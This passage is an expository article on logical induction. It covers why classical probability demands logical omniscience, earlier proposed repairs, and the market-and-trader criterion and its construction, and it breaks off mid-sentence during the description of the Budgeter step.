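# Logical induction and partial prediction by reasoners with limited computation

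## Why does ordinary probability theory not fit a reasoner who cannot think of everything?

Logical induction is a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power should assign probabilities to logical and mathematical claims. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues introduced it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in *Logical Induction* (2016). In their setting, a slow mechanical process proves theorems while the reasoner assigns probabilities to finitely many claims each day and revises them as theorems come in. The aim is to have sensible probabilities well before the proofs arrive. The paper contains an algorithm that achieves this, though its inventors describe it as theoretically interesting but impractical.

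A reasoner who cannot think of everything always has more questions open than answered. So the theory also covers partial prediction, which means making predictions about some questions while leaving the others open. Standard probability theory does not handle either logical claims or open questions well.

### Two ways of not knowing

You can know what program a computer is running and still be unsure of its output. The input may depend on a coin toss you did not see. Or the program may work out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, a calculation you have not done.

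You can learn how the coin landed only by looking, and you can then use Bayes' theorem to revise your beliefs. But you can work out the digit just by thinking, without observing the outside world. Garrabrant and colleagues call the first kind of uncertainty empirical and the second logical. Most real problems involve both. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, an essay on reasoners smaller than the world they live in, describes an extreme case in which an agent knows the exact physics and starting state of its universe but still cannot work out most of what follows.

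Some vocabulary from logic makes the second kind precise. A *sentence* is a claim in a formal language, such as "this program outputs 3 on input 7". *Axioms* are sentences accepted without argument, and a *theory*, written Γ, is a set of axioms. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, which describes the whole numbers with addition and multiplication. A *proof* is a finite list of sentences in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. One such rule is modus ponens, by which B follows from A and "if A then B". A *theorem* is the last sentence of a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, but finding one can take any amount of time, and a year of failed searching does not show that no proof exists.

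### Why every theorem gets probability 1

Probability theory spreads a total weight of 1 over possible worlds. A *world* assigns true or false to every sentence, and the probability of a sentence is the total weight of the worlds where it is true. Probabilities are *coherent* if they obey the laws of probability over all worlds consistent with the logical theory.

Suppose A implies B. Every world where A is true is then a world where B is true, so the B-worlds are the A-worlds plus perhaps some others:

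P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) ≥ P(A).

Now let B be a theorem. B is true in every world consistent with the axioms, so no such world has A true and B false. Every sentence A therefore implies B, including "1 + 1 = 2", which has probability 1. B must be at least as probable, so it also has probability 1.

The sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" can be proved by arithmetic if it is true and disproved if it is false. Its only coherent probability is therefore 1 or 0, even for a reasoner who has not seen the proof. The natural answer of 10% is incoherent in either case.

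Philosophers call this requirement *logical omniscience*, meaning that a coherent reasoner already knows every consequence of what it knows. A reasoner could meet it for the 87,653rd digit by computing the digit, but in general no amount of computation is enough. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently rich theory leaves some sentences undecided, and no computable extension of it decides them all. MIRI points out that the same obstacle applies to probabilities, so no computable assignment is fully coherent with such a theory.

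### The Dutch book argument

Frank Ramsey in 1931 and Bruno de Finetti in 1937 used an argument about betting to explain why anyone should follow the laws of probability. On their reading, someone who gives a sentence a probability of 60% should regard 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, and should be willing to buy or sell the ticket at that price.

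Suppose someone gives 60% probability to "the program outputs 0 on input 7" and also 60% to "the program outputs 1 on input 7". A bookie sells them a ticket on each statement for 60 cents, and each ticket pays $1 if its statement is true. The bettor has spent $1.20, but the program cannot output both numbers, so they get back at most $1 and always lose at least 20 cents. A set of bets with a guaranteed loss is called a *Dutch book*. Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* cites the general theorem that if nobody can make a Dutch book against your degrees of belief, they obey the laws of probability.

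Now the bettor sets a price of 10 cents on a ticket that pays a dollar if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. A bookie who has calculated the digit sells the bettor tickets at that price if it is not a 7 and buys them if it is. Because the digit is the same in every possible world, this also counts as a guaranteed loss.

In *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990), the philosopher Ellery Eells wrote that to exploit a bettor, a bookie needs skill in logic and mathematics but no more knowledge of matters of fact than the bettor has. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues credit Eells with the objection that the bookie only has to know one logical fact that the bettor does not, so only a logically omniscient bettor is safe, which is an implausibly strong standard.

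The complaint seems fair, because losing a bet to someone with a faster computer is no clearer a sign of bad reasoning than losing to someone who peeked at the coin. Some philosophers still keep omniscience as an ideal. But the ideal reasoner has already computed the digit, so it can't guide a reasoner who must bet before computing it.

### Three repairs

In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950), the British mathematician I. J. Good required much less of a reasoner than a complete set of numerical probabilities. He started from a "body of beliefs", a limited set of comparisons such as "I believe more strongly that it will rain tomorrow than that this roof will collapse", and did not assume that a person can compare any two beliefs. For Good, a theory of probability is a fixed method for deriving new comparisons from the ones you have. A body of beliefs is reasonable if reasoning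 from it leads to no contradiction, and Good presumed it reasonable until a contradiction appeared.

This approach allows beliefs to have gaps, and in practice a contradiction only counts against you once somebody finds it. But the comparisons come from personal judgment, so two people with opposite hunches about an open conjecture can both remain reasonable as long as neither hunch leads to a contradiction.

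In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking, in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, discussed an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. Someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π must compute the digit to comply with probability theory, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Eells describes Hacking's solution as replacing logical possibility with personal possibility. A sentence is personally possible for you if you do not know it to be false. You have to give a sentence probability 1 only if you know it is true, and you have to add the probabilities of two alternatives only if you know that they exclude each other. In the demanding sense of "know" used here, a man can know p, know "if p then q", and know that modus ponens is valid, yet not know q because he never put them together. Hacking also required that the bookie know no more than the bettor.

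Eells thought this was too permissive because it lets reasoners set the standard for their own logical competence. If the bookie knows only what you know, the bookie will also miss any incoherence you have missed, so you count as rational as long as you are not aware of being incoherent.

In 1983, Garber approached the problem through an example from the history of science. Astronomers had known about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit for more than half a century when Einstein used it in 1915 to support his theory of gravity. The philosopher Clark Glymour had noticed that Bayesians, who treat degrees of belief as probabilities and learn by conditioning on evidence, cannot explain how the anomaly supported the theory. The probability of a theory T given evidence e is P(T and e) / P(e). If e is already known, P(e) is 1, the fraction equals P(T), and the evidence changes nothing. Garber argued that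 what was learned in 1915 was a logical fact, namely that the theory entails the anomaly. A logically omniscient reasoner would have known this as soon as the theory was formulated, and so could never learn it. Garber also found it absurd to require reasoners to know every logical fact but not every empirical one. In his view, not knowing the smallest prime above one million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

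Garber's remedy was to shrink the language. A scientist writes down only the sentences relevant to a particular problem, such as a hypothesis h, a piece of evidence e, and "h entails e". The calculation treats all three as indivisible units. They can be true or false in eight combinations, and Garber's extra condition rules out the one where h and "h entails e" are true but e is false. "h entails e" can then have a probability strictly between 0 and 1, and discovering the entailment can raise the probability of h. Garber proved that this also works for an infinite language in which every statement of the form "A entails B" is such a unit, with a trivial exception for statements in which a logical truth entails a contradiction.

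Eells objected to Garber's division between the logical truths a reasoner must be certain of and those it may doubt. Garber's reasoner must be certain of every truth of propositional logic in the small language, including ones too long for any human to check, yet it may doubt "for all x, if x is F then x is F", because the language would treat that sentence as an indivisible unit. The philosopher Colin Howson argues in *Putting on the Garber Style?* that no approach of Garber's type can solve the old-evidence problem and that classical Bayesian theory already can. Even if he is right, the digit of π remains a problem because it involves no old evidence.

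### The probability before the proof

Suppose someone assigns, for no reason, a probability of 99% to the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π being a 9, and spreads the last 1% over the other digits. This breaks none of Hacking's rules, and none of Garber's either, because Garber lets an indivisible sentence have any probability. Both explained how a reasoner may be uncertain about a logical truth, but not how uncertain to be. Garrabrant and colleagues start from the problem that relaxing the laws of probability until a proof arrives does not determine which probability to assign in the meantime.

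Garber had considered and rejected another approach, which he called the evolving probability model. In it, coherence is only a goal, and the reasoner repairs its beliefs as it discovers entailments. He complained that this gives too little guidance. If h has probability 0.5 and "h and e" has 0.3, and you then learn that h entails e, the two probabilities must become equal, but you could lower h to 0.3, raise "h and e" to 0.5, or move both to 0.7. He also disliked being able to say so little about what a rational person believes at any given time, since the theorems of probability would apply only at the end of inquiry.

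Logical induction takes roughly the approach that Garber rejected, so his second complaint is a good test of it. Coherence in the limit is not enough. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a reasoner could be 100% sure of both "the program outputs 0 on input 7" and "the program outputs 1 on input 7" until it runs the program, then correct itself, and still be coherent in the limit. Starting from computable but incoherent probabilities and conditioning on each new theorem does not work well either, because, according to MIRI, the beliefs swing wildly as the theorems accumulate.

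Eells suggested that the complexity of a logical fact should determine whether a rational person must see it or may miss it, but he did not construct a measure of complexity. Computer science has a standard one for procedures. A procedure runs in *polynomial time* if a fixed formula such as n² or 5n³ caps the number of steps it takes on a task of size n. For n = 100, n³ is one million. Trying every combination of 100 yes-or-no choices takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, which no computer will finish. Polynomial time is a rough stand-in for "feasible" and a generous one, since n¹⁰⁰ also qualifies. A sequence is *efficiently computable* if a program can produce its nth item in time polynomial in n.

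Logical induction applies this measure to the bookies' betting strategies rather than to the facts. Roughly, it requires that no efficiently computable strategy make unlimited profit from the reasoner at limited risk.

### Partial and non-simultaneous prediction

A coherent probability assignment includes a probability for every question at once. A reasoner with finite time gives and revises its probabilities for different questions at different times, which is *non-simultaneous prediction*. Its predictions can also be partial in several senses that are easy to confuse.

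On any day, a reasoner can list only finitely many sentences with their probabilities, and this list is its *belief state*. Garber used small languages for a similar reason, to include only what the problem needs. The 2017 paper assigns probability 0 to any sentence missing from the list. This 0 doesn't mean the reasoner thinks the sentence is false. If the list contains neither "this program halts" nor "this program never halts", both get probability 0, although one of them must be true. Logical induction still treats the 0 as a price at which others may buy.

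A hypothesis can also be partial. Someone may be convinced that every second symbol in a stream of data is a 1 and have no view about the symbols in between. This is an *incomplete model*, which fixes some features of the data and is compatible with many probability distributions for the rest. Ordinary Bayesian updating cannot use such a model. MIRI explains that each hypothesis must assign definite probabilities to the possible observations, because otherwise there is no way to determine how much an observation should change the hypothesis's probability.

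The third sense applies to the guarantees that one can prove about a reasoner. Many theorems about logical induction concern a sequence of questions and the reasoner's answer to the nth question on day n. Its probabilities are right *in a timely manner* if they are approximately right by that day, once n is large enough. For the digits of π, such a guarantee covers the thousandth digit on day 1,000, if 1,000 is large enough, but doesn't cover what the reasoner believes that day about the millionth. A reasoner could have a very long belief state and still have only guarantees of this kind. It could also learn from an incomplete model while putting a probability on every symbol the model leaves open.

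## What is a logical inductor, and what must it predict on a given day?

A *logical inductor* is a sequence of daily probabilities that no efficiently computable betting strategy can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues define it in terms of a stock market. Each sentence has a share that pays a dollar if the sentence is true, like the tickets in the Dutch book argument. The share's price is the reasoner's probability for the sentence, and anyone may buy or sell at that price.

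### One column a day

A *pricing* is a computable function that gives each sentence a rational number between 0 and 1. A *market* is a computable sequence of pricings P₁, P₂, P₃, …, one for each day. If Pₙ(φ) = 0.75, a share of the sentence φ costs 75 cents on day n. These definitions don't require sensible prices, so a program that prices every sentence at 50 cents every day is also a market.

That program covers infinitely many sentences with one rule. A belief state is a pricing with finite support, meaning that it assigns nonzero prices to only finitely many sentences.

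Garrabrant and colleagues picture the reasoner's work as a large spreadsheet. The rows are all the sentences of the language, in some fixed order, and each column is a day. On day n the reasoner fills in finitely many cells of column n, and a blank cell counts as 0. The top of such a spreadsheet might look like this:

| Sentence | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
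| The fifth decimal digit of π is a 9 | | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (Goldbach's conjecture) | | | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| The 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 | | | | 0.10 |

The reasoner has to write out its beliefs because what it already knows differs from what it could work out with more time. Most people know that 1 + 1 is even, but they have to count to tell whether a written-out sum of thirty or so ones is even. A reasoner who has noticed that only the number of ones matters can program a computer to fill in as many of the cells for these sums each day as time allows. A reasoner who learns a new fact about the gaps between primes can return to an old row, such as the one for the conjecture that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, and enter a different probability in today's column.

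No column is ever complete, and the definition of a market doesn't require it to be. The list of priced sentences can grow from day to day, but on any day infinitely many have not yet been priced.

### Theorems and plausible worlds

The reasoner also receives a growing list of established sentences, much like a public database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs. This list is modeled as a *deductive process*, a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences D₁, D₂, D₃, …, each containing the one before. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters, but the definition doesn't require the sentences to be theorems of anything.

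A proof search with a fixed budget either finds a proof in time or doesn't. *Math for AI safety*, a 2026 survey for mathematicians, presents logical induction as one way to assign something like a probability to sentences that such a search has neither proved nor disproved.

Worlds provide a way to value shares in sentences that are still open, which is needed to judge the prices. A world can be any assignment of true and false to sentences, even one that makes both A and "not A" true. A world is *plausible* on day n if it obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything in Dₙ true. These rules treat an equation, or a sentence that begins "for every x", as a single unit, regardless of what is inside it.

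On day 1 there may therefore be a plausible world where 1 + 1 = 2 is false, and another where the 87,653rd digit of π is both a 7 and an 8. These worlds stop being plausible once the list includes theorems that rule them out. Even on day 1, there is no plausible world where the digit both is and is not a 7.

This weak kind of consistency is useful because a limited reasoner can check it. For any finite set of sentences, the reasoner can go through the combinations of true and false and rule out those that break a rule or contradict the list. Checking consistency with all of Peano arithmetic would require knowing every consequence of its axioms. If the process eventually lists every theorem of a theory, the two notions agree in the end, because the worlds that stay plausible forever are exactly those consistent with the theory.

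Garber made nearly the same distinction. Eells objected that some propositional truths are too long to check, but this objection is weaker against logical induction because the distinction is used only to value a portfolio. A logical inductor may misprice a long propositional truth for years.

### Trades as shares plus cash

Suppose that on day 7 a share of φ costs 40 cents and a share of ψ costs 30 cents. Someone buys three shares of φ and sells two of ψ. The purchase costs $1.20, the sale brings in 60 cents, and the whole trade reads

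−0.60 + 3φ − 2ψ.

The number at the front is the cash term. The trade's value in a world comes from replacing each sentence with 1 if it is true there and 0 if it is false. If φ is true and ψ is false, the trade is worth $2.40. If φ is false and ψ is true, the trader has lost $2.60, because the seller of a share owes a dollar if the sentence is true.

The cash term always follows from the shares and the prices. A trade in several sentences is a sum of terms of the form

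(number of shares) × (sentence − price),

where a negative number of shares stands for a sale. If you replace each sentence by its own price, every term is 0. By the reasoner's own probabilities, then, every trade is fair, and a trader can come out ahead only where those probabilities are off.

Garrabrant and colleagues give an example of a trader who knows some arithmetic and thinks the market overprices Goldbach's conjecture. Shares of "1 + 1 = 2" cost 90 cents, shares of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" cost 5 cents and shares of Goldbach's conjecture cost 98 cents. The trader buys four shares of the true equation, sells three of the false one and sells one of the conjecture, for a net payment of $2.47. Once the deductive process has listed "1 + 1 = 2", the four shares are worth $4 and the trader owes nothing on the three sold shares. If the conjecture is true, the trader owes $1 on it and makes a profit of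 53 cents. If it is false, the profit is $1.53.

### What a trader may do with prices

The number of shares may depend on prices, past and present. A *trading strategy* for day n is a finite list of sentences with a formula beside each one that gives the number of shares to buy. The ingredients of a formula are

- the price of any sentence on any day up to day n,
- fixed rational numbers,
- addition and multiplication,
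- the larger of two quantities, max(x, y),
- and a safe form of division, 1/max(1, x), whose denominator cannot come near 0.

Subtraction, absolute values, the minimum of two quantities, and division by anything that stays above some fixed positive number all follow from these. For example, the formula max(0, price of φ on day 6 − price of ψ on day 7) gives 0.3 shares if those prices are 50 and 20 cents, and no shares if the second price is higher.

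In another of the paper's strategies, a trader compares the prices of φ and "not not φ", which have the same truth value in every plausible world. The trader buys the cheaper sentence and sells the more expensive one, and the number of shares traded of each equals the price difference in dollars. If φ is at 40 cents and "not not φ" is at 50 cents, the trader buys a tenth of a share of φ and sells a tenth of a share of "not not φ". The shares cancel out in every plausible world, and the trader keeps 1 cent.

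All these formulas are continuous, so a small enough change in prices makes only a small change in the order. The rule "buy one share if the price is below 50 cents, otherwise none" jumps at 50 cents, and no trader may use it. But a trader can come close. With p for the price, the formula

min(1, max(0, 100 × (0.5 − p)))

gives one share at 49 cents or less, half a share at 49.5 cents and none from 50 cents up.

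A trader's orders must vary continuously with prices because some sentences refer to the market itself. Let χ be the sentence "the price of χ today is below 50 cents". χ is true at any price below 50 cents and false at any other price. A trader whose orders could jump would buy below 50 cents, sell at 50 cents or above, and be right every time. This trader would buy or sell at every possible price. If a trader's order varies continuously and the trader buys at one price and sells at a higher one, there is a price in between at which it does neither. The algorithm that produces a logical inductor depends on this. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest thinking of a trader as someone who can read prices only to a finite number of decimal places.

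A *trader* is a sequence of trading strategies, one for each day. It is efficiently computable if some program can write down the strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. The strategy consists of formulas that take the market's prices as inputs. These prices are filled in after the program finishes, so the time limit doesn't cover evaluating the formulas. A trader can therefore react to prices that it couldn't compute within the limit.

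The definition limits traders to polynomial time for convenience. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a stricter limit, such as time proportional to n², would give "dumber" inductors that run faster.

### Two ways to profit

In one example, a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. The deductive process first lists the sentence on day 20.

After 19 days the trader has paid $9.50 for 19 shares. The sentence is still false in some plausible worlds, and in those the trader has lost $9.50. From day 20 on, the sentence is true in every plausible world, so each share is worth a dollar and the trader has made 50 cents per day of trading, or $10 by day 20 and $500 by day 1,000. The reasoner must trade at its own prices, so each day it receives 50 cents for a share on which it owes a dollar. However long the proof takes, the trader risks only 50 cents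 a day until it arrives, and the profit afterwards grows without limit.

In this example the shares eventually pay out. They don't have to. Take two sentences φ and ψ such that Peano arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents and 10 shares of ψ at 30 cents:

−5 + 10φ + 10ψ.

Before the process lists "φ or ψ", both sentences can be false in a plausible world, and in that world the trader has lost $5. Afterwards, at least one of them is true in every plausible world, so ten of the shares are worth $10. The portfolio is then worth at least $5 net, or $15 if both sentences are true.

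The simplest case pairs a sentence that the axioms leave undecided with its negation. One of the two is true in each plausible world from the first day, so the trader immediately makes exactly $5.

One such purchase earns a fixed sum, but if the prices stay at 20 and 30 cents and the trader buys every day, its gain grows without limit. If "φ or ψ" arrives on day 20, the trader is never down by more than the $95 it paid over the first 19 days, and on each day n from day 20 on, it is ahead by at least 5n dollars.

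This trader only ever pays out cash, since neither φ nor ψ will be proved and nobody will redeem a share. It still seems right to count the trades against the market. A reasoner who sells two tickets for 50 cents in total, when at least one must be a winner, is making a mistake even if nobody ever finds out which one it was. The definition of exploitation therefore uses the value of the trader's holdings in plausible worlds, not the money received.

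### Exploitation and its two bounds

Fix a market and a trader. For each day n, add up all the trades from day 1 to day n, and value the total in every world that is plausible on day n. Doing this for all days gives one large set of numbers:

{ W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ) : n is any day, and W is any world plausible on day n }.

Here Tᵢ is the trade that the trader makes on day i at the market's actual prices, and W(…) is its value in the world W. The trader *exploits* the market if this set is bounded below but not above. This means that the trader's plausible losses never exceed some fixed number of dollars, while its plausible gains have no such limit.

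The lower bound prevents a trader from exploiting the market merely by gambling. Let φ be a sentence that the axioms leave undecided, and consider one trader who buys a share of φ every day and another who sells one every day. Over n days, the buyer's gain if φ is true and the seller's gain if φ is false add up to exactly n dollars, whatever the prices, so at least one of the two gains must grow without limit. If unlimited gain in some plausible world were enough for exploitation, one of these traders would exploit any given market, and no market could meet the criterion. With the lower bound, neither trader exploits a market that keeps the price at 50 cents, because each could also lose without limit.

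The definition allows traders to profit, as long as each trader's winnings are bounded. It has to allow some profit because, for every theorem, there is a trader with that theorem written into its program that buys one share of it on day 1 and then stops. If the price was below a dollar, the trader makes a profit. A market that allowed no profit would have to price every theorem at exactly 1 on the first day, which would make the reasoner logically omniscient.

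A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion* relative to a deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market relative to that process. Such a market is a logical inductor over that process.

### What the criterion requires on a given day

The criterion requires nothing on any single day. A logical inductor could leave column 1,000 blank, or write a 1 in every cell it fills. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days. A trader's order on one day covers a finite number of shares, each worth at most a dollar, so finitely many days of bad prices change the trader's worth by a finite amount.

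But a row cannot stay blank forever unless the process refutes its sentence. A blank cell is an offer to sell at 0, so if the market never lists φ, a trader can take one free share every day with no risk of loss. If the process never rules φ out, then on every day n there is a plausible world where φ is true and the trader's shares are worth n dollars, so the trader exploits the market. The market must therefore price φ above 0 at some point, although the criterion doesn't set a deadline.

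A logical inductor faces deadlines only for endless lists of sentences. Suppose a program can quickly write down the nth theorem in such a list, even if the theorem's proof is enormously long. A trader can ask for a share of the nth theorem on day n. If the market never had a price for the nth theorem on day n, the trader would collect free shares in endlessly many true sentences. The reasoner therefore has to keep up with every list of this kind in the long run, but it may fall behind on any particular entry.

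This is non-simultaneous prediction in a strict form, since the test applies to the spreadsheet as a whole and never to one column.

### Comparison with the Dutch book test

The classical test has the same arithmetic. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), a paper on whether language models can update probabilities correctly, writes it out. An agent assigns a probability q to each of several events and takes a stake s in each one, positive for a purchase and negative for a sale. Each stake pays

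s × (1 − q) if the event happens and s × (0 − q) if it does not.

In a Dutch book, the agent's total is negative in every possible outcome. Each term in that total is a number of shares times the difference between truth value and price, as in a trade.

Multiplying all the stakes by 100 multiplies the loss by 100, so the size of the loss from a single Dutch book means little. *From Prompts to Posteriors* therefore treats Dutch books as a yes-or-no diagnostic. A softer test measures the guaranteed loss relative to the stakes, which separates slight from gross incoherence. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) traces this idea to work by Schervish and colleagues in 2002 and 2003.

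Logical induction relaxes the classical test in a different way. A bettor who gives 60% to each of two incompatible sentences fails the classical test immediately. A market that does so for one day loses a fixed sum and may still be a logical inductor. It fails only if some trader that can write down its strategies in polynomial time can keep making money from the market's mistakes without limit. Eells's bookie needed only a single logical fact to exploit a bettor, but here one such fact is not enough to exploit anyone who eventually learns it.

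Garrabrant and colleagues describe their criterion as a weakening of the rule against Dutch books. It is weaker in the ways described above, but stricter in one respect, because a trader doesn't have to win in every outcome as a bookie does. The trader needs only unlimited gains in some plausible worlds and limited losses in all of them.

The LessWrong essay *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* shows how much this adds. Suppose the prices never change and are perfectly consistent, so that no Dutch book against them exists. Some of the priced sentences describe the opening of an infinite string of bits that the axioms leave undetermined. There are 2ᵐ possible openings of length m, and exactly one is correct, so their prices add up to 1 dollar and at least one of them costs no more than 1/2ᵐ dollars.

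A trader goes through all the openings, one a day. Each day it sells the shares it bought the day before, at the same price, and spends 1 dollar on the next opening, so it never has more than 1 dollar at risk. When it reaches the cheap opening of length 10, the dollar buys at least 1,024 shares, and at length 20 it buys more than a million. Each time, those shares pay out in some plausible world, so the trader's best plausible worth has no upper limit and the trader exploits the prices.

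According to the essay, the criterion therefore contains two conditions. The first forbids arbitrage, meaning a gain in every plausible world. The second, which the essay calls "Occamian", forbids pricing any sentence so far below what it might be worth that a trader can accumulate cheap shares.

The author concludes that the criterion is probably too strong. A logical inductor's prices converge over time, but the prices they converge to are constant and so are not a logical inductor. The author suggests two weaker definitions of exploitation. One would ignore gains that occur only in a set of worlds with probability zero. The other would require the trader's worth to grow towards infinity in some world, since the trader in the example is down a dollar on most days and only occasionally shoots up. A reply below the essay sketches a trader that beats constant prices even under the second definition.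 This trader looks for ever longer combinations of sentences, the nth priced at no more than 1/2ⁿ dollars, and spends 1/2ⁿ dollars on each. It spends at most a dollar in total, and if all the sentences are true, every purchase pays at least a dollar.

The example shows that even perfect coherence is not sufficient for the criterion. This result is strange, but it takes no usable option away from a bounded reasoner. Constant prices that are fully coherent with a theory like Peano arithmetic are not computable, and traders can already exploit incoherent constant prices through ordinary arbitrage.

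### Existence without uniqueness

The main theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues is that, for every deductive process, some computable sequence of belief states satisfies this demanding criterion. A logical inductor therefore exists for every theory whose axioms a program can list, including Peano arithmetic. Each day's prices form a finite list, so the reasoner can compute them in full, one day at a time. However, the theorem puts no limit on how long each day's computation takes, since only the traders have to run in polynomial time.

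The theorem allows more than one set of prices. The Alignment Forum post *the set of logical inductors is not convex* constructs two logical inductors over Peano arithmetic that keep giving different prices to sentences on an infinite list. The nth sentence, much like χ, says that the first market's price for it on day n is below 50 cents. That price approaches 50 cents as n grows. The second market is built to withstand traders who have enough time to compute the first market's prices, so its price for the nth sentence on day n approaches 1 dollar if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false.

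Both markets satisfy the criterion, but their average does not. The average price is close to 75 cents whenever the sentence is true and close to 25 cents whenever it is false. A trader can therefore tell from the price whether the sentence is true, buy at 75 cents if it is or sell at 25 if it isn't, and make about 25 cents each time.

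## How can prices be found that no trader exploits?

A logical inductor's prices must be safe from exploitation by every efficiently computable trader, and there are infinitely many. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor exists by giving an algorithm that constructs one. Each day the algorithm combines traders from a growing list into one pooled trader. It then sets the day's prices, which are the reasoner's beliefs, so that the pooled trader can gain almost nothing.

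The algorithm has three parts. Budgeter limits what each trader can lose, TradingFirm combines the traders into a pool, and MarketMaker sets the prices. MarketMaker moves last. Traders submit formulas that depend on the prices instead of fixed orders, so MarketMaker can calculate what the pool would buy or sell at any prices before setting them.

### Prices at which a trade gains nothing

Suppose a trader orders 0.8 − p shares of φ when the price is p dollars. At 60 cents it buys 0.2 shares, and at 90 cents it sells 0.1. At 80 cents it makes no trade, so it gains nothing.

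Some traders have no price at which they stay out. One might buy a share of φ at any price. If MarketMaker sets the price at $1, that trader can't profit, because a share is never worth more than $1. Likewise, a trader who always sells can't profit at a price of $0. A price is therefore safe if the trader doesn't trade at it, if it is $1 and the trader buys, or if it is $0 and the trader sells.

To show that safe prices exist for all sentences at once, Garrabrant and colleagues use a rule for adjusting prices:

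new price = max(0, min(1, old price + number of shares ordered at the old prices)).

The rule raises a price if the trader wants to buy, up to a limit of $1, and lowers it if the trader wants to sell, down to a limit of $0. So it leaves a set of prices unchanged exactly when all of them are safe. Mathematicians call such a set of prices a *fixed point* of the rule. The rule adds shares to dollars, which makes no economic sense, but this is harmless because only the unchanged prices matter.

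At a fixed point, the trade can't make money in any world. Its value is a sum of terms, each equal to (number of shares) × (truth value − price). If the trader buys, the price is 1, so (truth value − price) is 0 or −1. If the trader sells, the number of shares is negative and the price is 0, so (truth value − price) is 0 or 1. No term is positive, even in a world that breaks the rules of logic.

In *Logical inductor construction*, the wiki author IssaRice explains the rule as a series of retries. You try a price, look at what the trader would order, and raise the price if it would buy or lower it if it would sell. The adjustments get smaller as the orders do. However, repeating the rule doesn't always lead to a fixed point. One example is the earlier trader who buys the cheaper of φ and "not not φ" and sells the other. At prices of 40 and 50 cents, it trades a tenth of a share of each, so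 the rule changes the prices to 50 and 40, then back to 40 and 50, and repeats this forever, even though any two equal prices would be a fixed point.

Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists even when retrying fails to find it. The theorem says that every continuous function from a cube to itself leaves at least one point unchanged. The possible prices of one sentence form a line from 0 to 1, those of two sentences a square, and those of k sentences a k-dimensional cube. The adjustment rule keeps prices inside the cube, and it is continuous because the trader's orders vary continuously with the prices.

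The theorem isn't needed when there is only one sentence to price. The rule can't lower a price of $0 or raise a price of $1, so there is some price from $0 to $1 that it leaves unchanged. This argument fails with several sentences, because the order for one sentence may depend on the price of another.

### Why orders may not jump

The forbidden trader buys one share of φ when the price is below 50 cents and sells one when it is 50 cents or above. For this trader, the rule moves every price below 50 cents to $1 and every other price to 0, so the rule has no fixed point.

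A cleverer pricing rule would not help, because at every price there is a world where the trader gains at least 50 cents that day. The trader gains more than 50 cents if the price is below 50 cents and φ is true, and at least 50 cents if the price is 50 cents or higher and φ is false.

If φ is an ordinary sentence, this trader may well lose money, since φ's truth value doesn't depend on its price. But MarketMaker has no access to the truth value, so it must set prices that the trader can't exploit whether φ is true or false.

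If a trader instead orders 100 × (0.5 − p) shares, capped at one share bought or sold, there is a safe price at 50 cents. But to keep the trader's possible gain below a tenth of a cent, MarketMaker has to set the price within about two thousandths of a cent of 50 cents. It would need even more precision if the order changed more sharply with the price.

Garrabrant and colleagues mention an alternative to continuous formulas, in which traders submit a range of acceptable trades at each price instead of a single order. The trader whose order switches between buying one share and selling one share at 50 cents could then accept any trade in that range at that price, including no trade.

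### Searching for rational prices

Brouwer's theorem shows that safe prices exist but gives no way to compute them. These prices may also be irrational numbers, while a belief state contains only rational ones. For example, a trader who orders 0.5 − p² shares when the price is p dollars stops trading only when p is √0.5, or 0.7071…

MarketMaker therefore allows the day's trade a small gain, at most 1/2ⁿ dollars in any world on day n. This limit is 50 cents on day 1, 25 cents on day 2 and about a tenth of a cent on day 10. MarketMaker checks the possible belief states one by one and takes the first whose prices meet this limit.

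In the example, the trader buys 0.01 shares at a price of 70 cents and gains 0.3 cents if φ is true. That gain is within the allowance up to day 8. A price of 70.7 cents would keep the gain within the allowance up to day 14.

The search always ends. The trade's best possible gain varies continuously with prices and is at most 0 at the fixed point, so it stays below the allowance at all prices close enough to that point, and some of those prices are rational. Each test also takes finitely many steps, because a trade involves finitely many sentences, and k sentences have only 2ᵏ combinations of true and false.

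The allowances add up to a finite amount:

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … + 1/2ⁿ < 1.

If MarketMaker sets prices against the same trader every day, that trader's total gain stays below one dollar in every world, so the trader can't exploit the market.

MarketMaker doesn't use the list of theorems. If the pool contained only a trader who buys "1 + 1 = 3" at any price, MarketMaker could price that sentence at a dollar forever. The trader couldn't exploit this price, but it would be absurd as a belief. Prices become sensible because the pool contains other traders and theorems determine how much each of them may still bet.

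### A budget for each trader

If one trader in a pool gains without limit while another loses without limit, the losses can cancel the gains. MarketMaker could then hold the pool's total gain below a dollar even though one trader exploited the market. Budgeter prevents this by giving each trader a fixed budget of b dollars.

Before a trade, Budgeter considers every world that is plausible that day. In each one it adds b to the value of the trader's earlier trades, which gives the money the trader has left in that world. It compares this with what the trader would lose there today and multiplies the whole order by

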